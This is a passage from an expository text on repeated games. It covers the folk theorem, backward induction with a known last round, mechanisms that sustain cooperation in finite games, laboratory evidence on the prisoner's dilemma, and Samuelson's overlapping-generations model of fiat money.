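Permanent punishment can sustain many patterns besides steady cooperation. Suppose that Ann always cooperates and Ben defects every third day, and that both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. Ann averages 2 per day and Ben about 3.67. The arrangement is unfair to Ann, but she would get only 1 per day after departing from it, so she keeps to it as long as γ is above about 0.74.

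The folk theorem generalises this example. If some pattern of play gives each player a long-run average above the minimum that the other could hold them to, then some perfect equilibrium gives the players those same averages, provided γ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Games with three or more players need a further condition, which ensures that the others can punish a deviator without punishing themselves. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

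Similar results hold without discounting. If the players care only about their average reward, a single defection gains nothing, so it is easy to deter. In *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, Rubinstein (1979) studied players who count such a gain. He showed that they too can sustain any constant outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to, and that the punishments need not last forever. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows, so two such rounds are enough punishment before the players go back to cooperating.

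The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict that players will cooperate. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, and so are countless patterns that mix cooperation and defection. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game.

### Backward induction from a known last round

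Suppose instead that Ann and Ben know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. The argument for defection starts at the end:

1. In round 100 there is no future to protect, so both defect, whatever has happened before.
2. In round 99 both know that they will defect in round 100 anyway. Cooperating now cannot earn anything later, so both defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

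Each player gets a total of 100 instead of a possible 300. The players also defect throughout a game of a million rounds, so making the game longer never brings them closer to cooperation. Allowing threats that are not credible does not help either, because Rasmusen shows that every equilibrium still leads to defection in every round. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the infinite game, but that game has other equilibria, which a known last round removes.

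Still, always defecting is not the best reply to every opponent. Against one who is certain to use permanent punishment, it earns 5 + 99 = 104, while cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting earns 302. The argument for defecting depends on each player expecting the other to reason the same way. It requires common knowledge, meaning that both players know the length of the game and that both are rational, both know that both know this, and so on.

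The argument against cooperation can apply even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end. Suppose that each round has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, but both players know the game cannot continue past round 1,000. Their chance of getting that far is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, but both would defect if they did, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 999, and the argument runs back to round 1 as before. Without the limit, the same players could cooperate, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 1/2. Rasmusen explains that with a limit, the maximum time remaining shrinks to zero. If the game has no limit, players who reach round 1,000 face the same prospects as they did at the start.

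For a single agent with γ = 0.9, cutting off everything after round 1,000 would make no noticeable difference, but for Ann and Ben it can reduce the expected total from 30 to 10. The truncation bound still limits what the distant rounds are worth to each player, but an equilibrium allows no profitable deviation, so even a tiny gain in the last round is enough to start the unravelling. The argument would also apply if physics set a last date and everybody knew it.

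### An endless game in which nobody cooperates

An infinite horizon does not always make cooperation possible. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 2 each, mutual defection gives 0 each, and a player who cooperates alone gets −3. The discount factor for round t is

1/2 + αᵗ/2

where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99, this starts at 0.995, falls to 0.68 by round 100 and approaches 0.5.

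If a lone defector gets 5, cooperation is impossible in the distant future, because cooperating forever is then worth only about 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Cooperation therefore unravels back to the first round, however close α is to 1. But if a lone defector gets 4, players with α close to 1 can sustain cooperation. The two games have the same horizon and discount factors, so the difference must come from the rewards. Benoît and Krishna conclude that distinguishing between finite and infinite horizons is of limited use for telling which games allow cooperation.

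In 1995, the economists Bernheim and Dasgupta studied repeated games whose probability of continuing falls towards zero. In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, both players always defect. But players who can cooperate by degrees, such as firms that choose how much to produce, may still do better. As the game becomes less likely to continue, they can cooperate by smaller and smaller amounts, which leaves less to gain from cheating. This works if the probabilities fall slowly enough, as in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

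### Cooperation in games that end

Cooperation also doesn't require an infinite horizon. Benoît and Krishna show that players can cooperate in a long finite game if each still has something to lose in the final stage and the other can credibly take it away. Game theorists have found several ways to meet these conditions.

**More than one equilibrium in the single game.** In 1985 Benoît and Krishna proved a folk theorem for finite games in which every player has two different equilibrium rewards in a single round. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but adding a third action can create another. Suppose each player may also retaliate. If both do, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −3. Neither player wants to retaliate first, but a player who expects retaliation does best to retaliate too, so mutual retaliation is an equilibrium.

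Ann and Ben can now plan to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100. If anyone defects earlier, both retaliate in round 100 instead. A player who defects in round 99 therefore gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in the last. Without discounting, each player gets 298 in total if both follow the plan. The plan assumes that the players can coordinate on the worse equilibrium after an early defection.

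Benoît and Krishna suggest that players can also create something to lose by each putting a small sum aside at the start. After the last round, both players name a division of the money, and they receive the money only if they name the same division. Both name an equal division if nobody has defected. If one player has defected, both name the division that gives everything to the other player.

With the payoffs in the first table, γ = 0.9 and a matching interest rate, deposits of about 0.00008 from each player grow into a total prize of 6 just after round 100. A player who defects in the last round gains 2 but loses a 3-point share of the prize one step later. That share is worth 2.7 when the player chooses whether to defect, so both players cooperate throughout. If the players can respond to each other often enough within a fixed period, such as a year, a prize of any size is enough.

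**Near-optimal play.** The economist Roy Radner suggested in 1980 that players might settle for slightly less than the best possible reward. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the game has 100 rounds and Ben uses permanent punishment. Ann's best deviation is to defect in the last round only, which gains her

2 × 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00006

as valued at the start. Cooperation throughout is worth about 30. If both players ignore gains below 0.0001, permanent punishment is an equilibrium.

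Benoît and Krishna mention two objections to this approach. When players judge gains by their average per round, a small average can add up to a large total. For example, a player who ignores an average loss of 0.01 would give up 100 over 10,000 rounds. If players judge gains by their total instead, a gain that is small compared with the whole game can be large compared with what remains. When Ann reaches round 100, she is choosing between 3 and 5, and it's hard to see why she should ignore the difference.

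**Doubt about the opponent.** David Kreps and his co-authors showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that players may cooperate if they are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. Suppose that Ann thinks there is a probability p that Ben is committed to permanent punishment by temperament. Otherwise he is strategic, and we can test whether strategic players would always defect. Without discounting, her totals over 100 rounds are as follows:

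| Ann's policy | Ben is committed | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 100 |
| Cooperate until Ben defects, then defect | 300 | 99 |

The cautious cooperator risks losing 1 for a chance of gaining 196, so she does better whenever p is above 1/197, or about 0.5 per cent. Always defecting is therefore not an equilibrium for strategic players. A strategic Ben also has a reason to act as if he were committed, because this encourages Ann to cooperate. In a game of only 10 rounds, p would have to be above about 6 per cent for cautious cooperation to do better.

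The doubt required is small, and it seems more realistic than complete confidence that the other player reasons flawlessly. But doubt can support outcomes other than cooperation. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that the right kind of doubt can support any outcome the folk theorem allows. They hoped to judge each outcome by the kind of irrationality needed to support it, but Benoît and Krishna show that this doesn't work, because a single kind of doubt can support all of the outcomes.

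Abraham Neyman showed in 1999 that cooperation is also possible when common knowledge of the number of rounds fails only very slightly. His players almost always know the exact number, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, but not infinitely many. Ann may be sure that the game won't go past round 100 but think that Ben might consider round 101 possible, and that Ben might think she considers round 102 possible. No round is then commonly known to be the last possible one, so the players have no round from which to start backward induction.

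Members of a family firm or a village die, but not all at once. In models with overlapping generations of players, each player has a known last round, and younger players can reward those who cooperated by treating them better near the end of their lives. The game as a whole must still continue without end.

A modeller therefore can't defend the infinite horizon by claiming that finite games never permit cooperation. The choice among these explanations can also matter for theories of morality. The economist Ken Binmore treats morality as a way of choosing among the equilibria of repeated social interaction. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, The Game of Life*, finds three viable approaches to such a theory when the horizon is finite, and they have different consequences for Binmore's account.

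### Rubinstein on how players see the game

In his 1979 article, Rubinstein called a finite sequence of games an "inadequate model" of repeated interaction, because threats lose their force in it. He admitted that an infinite planning horizon is "unrealistic", but defended it as an approximation to the situation he wanted to describe.

Rubinstein (1991) gave a different defence in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, arguing that a good model should describe a situation as the decision makers perceive it and need not follow the physical rules of the world. This would answer the objection that the universe is finite. If Ann and Ben never think about the end of their relationship, a model that includes it misdescribes their reasoning.

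Benoît and Krishna accept neither a finite nor an infinite horizon as generally correct, but they think Rubinstein goes too far in holding, by their account, that players generally perceive even a short game of known length as endless. They find it curious that otherwise rational players would see 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma this way. They also point out that people in experiments typically behave differently near the end, which an infinite model gives no reason to expect. Finite models in which players play near-optimally or are uncertain about their opponent fit that behaviour better.

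The criticism seems right about short games, but it doesn't refute Rubinstein's general principle. A model of players' perceptions should include the last round if they keep it in mind, and whether they do is a question for psychology.

An October 2025 paper tries to describe such perceptions mathematically. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, start from the observation that nobody can see the difference between a pile of a billion banknotes and a pile of a billion and one. They use an alternative set theory in which some numbers are so large that a player cannot tell them apart, and they apply it in two ways:

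- In the perspective view, the player distinguishes the rounds near the beginning and near the end, while everything in between merges into a single distant point.
- In the bird's-eye view, the player sees the whole game from above as a continuous stretch, in which a single round is too short to notice.

In the perspective view, players who add up rewards without discounting can cooperate in a very long prisoner's dilemma, because they cannot distinguish the immense total they get by cooperating from the slightly larger total they would get by defecting. But this only works if the rewards from cooperation are positive. Sakahara and Sato consider a game with rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and then subtract 4 from each. In the new game, cooperation gives −1 per round, and the same cooperative policies are no longer an equilibrium. Cooperation also disappears if the players discount or use the overtaking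 criterion.

The bird's-eye view better explains a related puzzle, Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to compete with it. The chain wants to scare rivals away with a price war, but a price war costs more than sharing the market. By backward induction, it never fights, and every rival enters. If there are very many towns and the chain looks at its business as a whole, a price war in one town costs it a share of its profits too small to notice. Its threat to fight everywhere is then credible, and the rivals stay out.

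I doubt that the perspective view can justify cooperation. In a game of fixed length, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change any player's reasons for acting, so it should not change the result. A player who sees all immense totals as equal would also be indifferent between 1 per round and 2 per round over the whole game, which is the same problem that undiscounted infinite sums have. People may well lose track of large numbers, but that doesn't mean they stop caring whether their income doubles.

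### What people do in the laboratory

Early experiments on whether a last round matters to real players had mixed results. Roth and Murnighan (1978) found that the share of people who cooperated in the first round rose from 19 to 36 per cent as the continuation probability rose from about 0.1 to 0.9. In their 1983 experiment it rose from 18 per cent to 37 per cent at a probability of 0.5, then fell to 29 per cent at 0.9. In both experiments the subjects played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

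In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had subjects play each other anonymously through computers, in sessions of up to 60 people. No two subjects met in more than one repeated game, and the pairings ensured that nobody's choices could influence the people they met later. Each 200 points earned a dollar. In half of the sessions, the roll of a die decided after each round whether the game continued. In the other half, games had a fixed length equal to the average length of the random ones. For example, a continuation probability of 3/4 gives four rounds on average, so the matching fixed game had exactly four.

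Dal Bó compared games with a random ending to games with a fixed ending and the same expected number of rounds. Matching the length matters because people might cooperate more in longer games for reasons unrelated to possible future punishment. People cooperated more in the first round when the ending was random. In the last round of the fixed games, they cooperated about as often as in one-shot games. The cooperation rate was 38 per cent in random-ending games with a continuation probability of 3/4, compared with 9 per cent in one-shot games.

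He also used two sets of rewards to test the theory's thresholds:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points each if both cooperate | 65 | 75 |
| Points each if both defect | 35 | 45 |
| Points for a lone defector | 100 | 100 |
| Points for a lone cooperator | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest continuation probability at which permanent punishment works | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Outcomes with mutual cooperation at a probability of 1/2 | Under 3% | Almost 19% |

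A continuation probability of 1/2 falls between the two thresholds, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in game 2. The subjects did cooperate more in that game, but at least one player still defected in more than four fifths of outcomes.

Experience widened the gap between the two kinds of game. In the games of fixed length, cooperation started above 20 per cent and fell as the subjects learned to defect, while in some of the games with a random ending they learned to cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each subject play between 23 and 77 games with a random ending. Cooperation declined with experience to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium. The theory is less helpful where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko write that it is still unclear what exactly determines cooperation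 in these experiments.

The results for games of fixed length don't fit strict backward induction either. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyzes earlier experiments and reports a new one that varied the rewards and the number of rounds. Backward induction predicts defection from the first round in every version, but these changes significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. With experience, subjects tended to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, and that round moved earlier as they played more games. They seem to learn backward induction gradually, starting from the last round.

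No laboratory session can go on forever, and Dal Bó's subjects presumably knew that. His random games therefore also had a latest possible round, and strict backward induction would rule out cooperation in them. The subjects cooperated anyway, which suggests that people ignore an end that is remote enough. This supports applying Rubinstein's principle to long relationships with no obvious end. But the same subjects noticed the last round of a short fixed game, so the evidence does not support treating every repeated game as endless.

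### Money that nobody can eat

The lack of a last period can also give value to things that are useless in themselves. In 1958 Samuelson published a model in which people live for two periods, so each generation is young while the previous one is old. Suppose each young person has 10 loaves of bread and each old person has none, bread goes stale within a period, and all generations are the same size. People get a utility of √c from eating c loaves in a period, and they don't discount future utility.

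A young person who eats all 10 loaves has a lifetime utility of √10 + 0, or about 3.16. Eating 5 loaves in each period would give 2√5, or about 4.47. But she can't store bread or lend it to an old person, who will be dead before the loan is due. Lending to another young person would not help, because he will have no bread in old age either.

Paper money solves the problem. Suppose a government gives each old person in the first period one note. Each of them uses it to buy 5 loaves from the young. When the young grow old, they use the notes to buy the same amount from the next generation, and so on. Everyone gains, including the first old people, who would otherwise have had nothing to eat. The notes are worthless in themselves, and each person accepts one only because she expects somebody else to accept it later.

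If everyone knows that period 100 is the last, the young people of that period will refuse the notes, since they will never be able to spend them. The young of period 99 can foresee this, so they refuse the notes too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the notes are worthless from the first. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this happens however distant the last period is.

An unknown end does much less damage. If each period has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, a young person chooses how many loaves x to sell by maximising

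√(10 − x) + 0.9√x

assuming that a note will still buy the same amount next period. The best x is about 4.5, so money keeps most of its value. But if the same people know of a latest possible period, its young will refuse the notes, and money loses its value again, even if the economy will almost certainly end long before then.

Money can still be worthless in the endless economy. If each generation expects the next to refuse the notes, it refuses them too, and this is also an equilibrium. A finite economy can use money if someone promises to redeem it in the last period, much as a final prize lets players cooperate in a finite game. But a note backed by a promise of 5 loaves is no longer intrinsically worthless.

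Each person in this model lives for at most two periods and adds up at most two rewards. Only the sequence of generations is infinite, so the objection that no agent can collect infinitely many rewards does not apply. The outcome depends on whether there is a last period whose date everyone knows.
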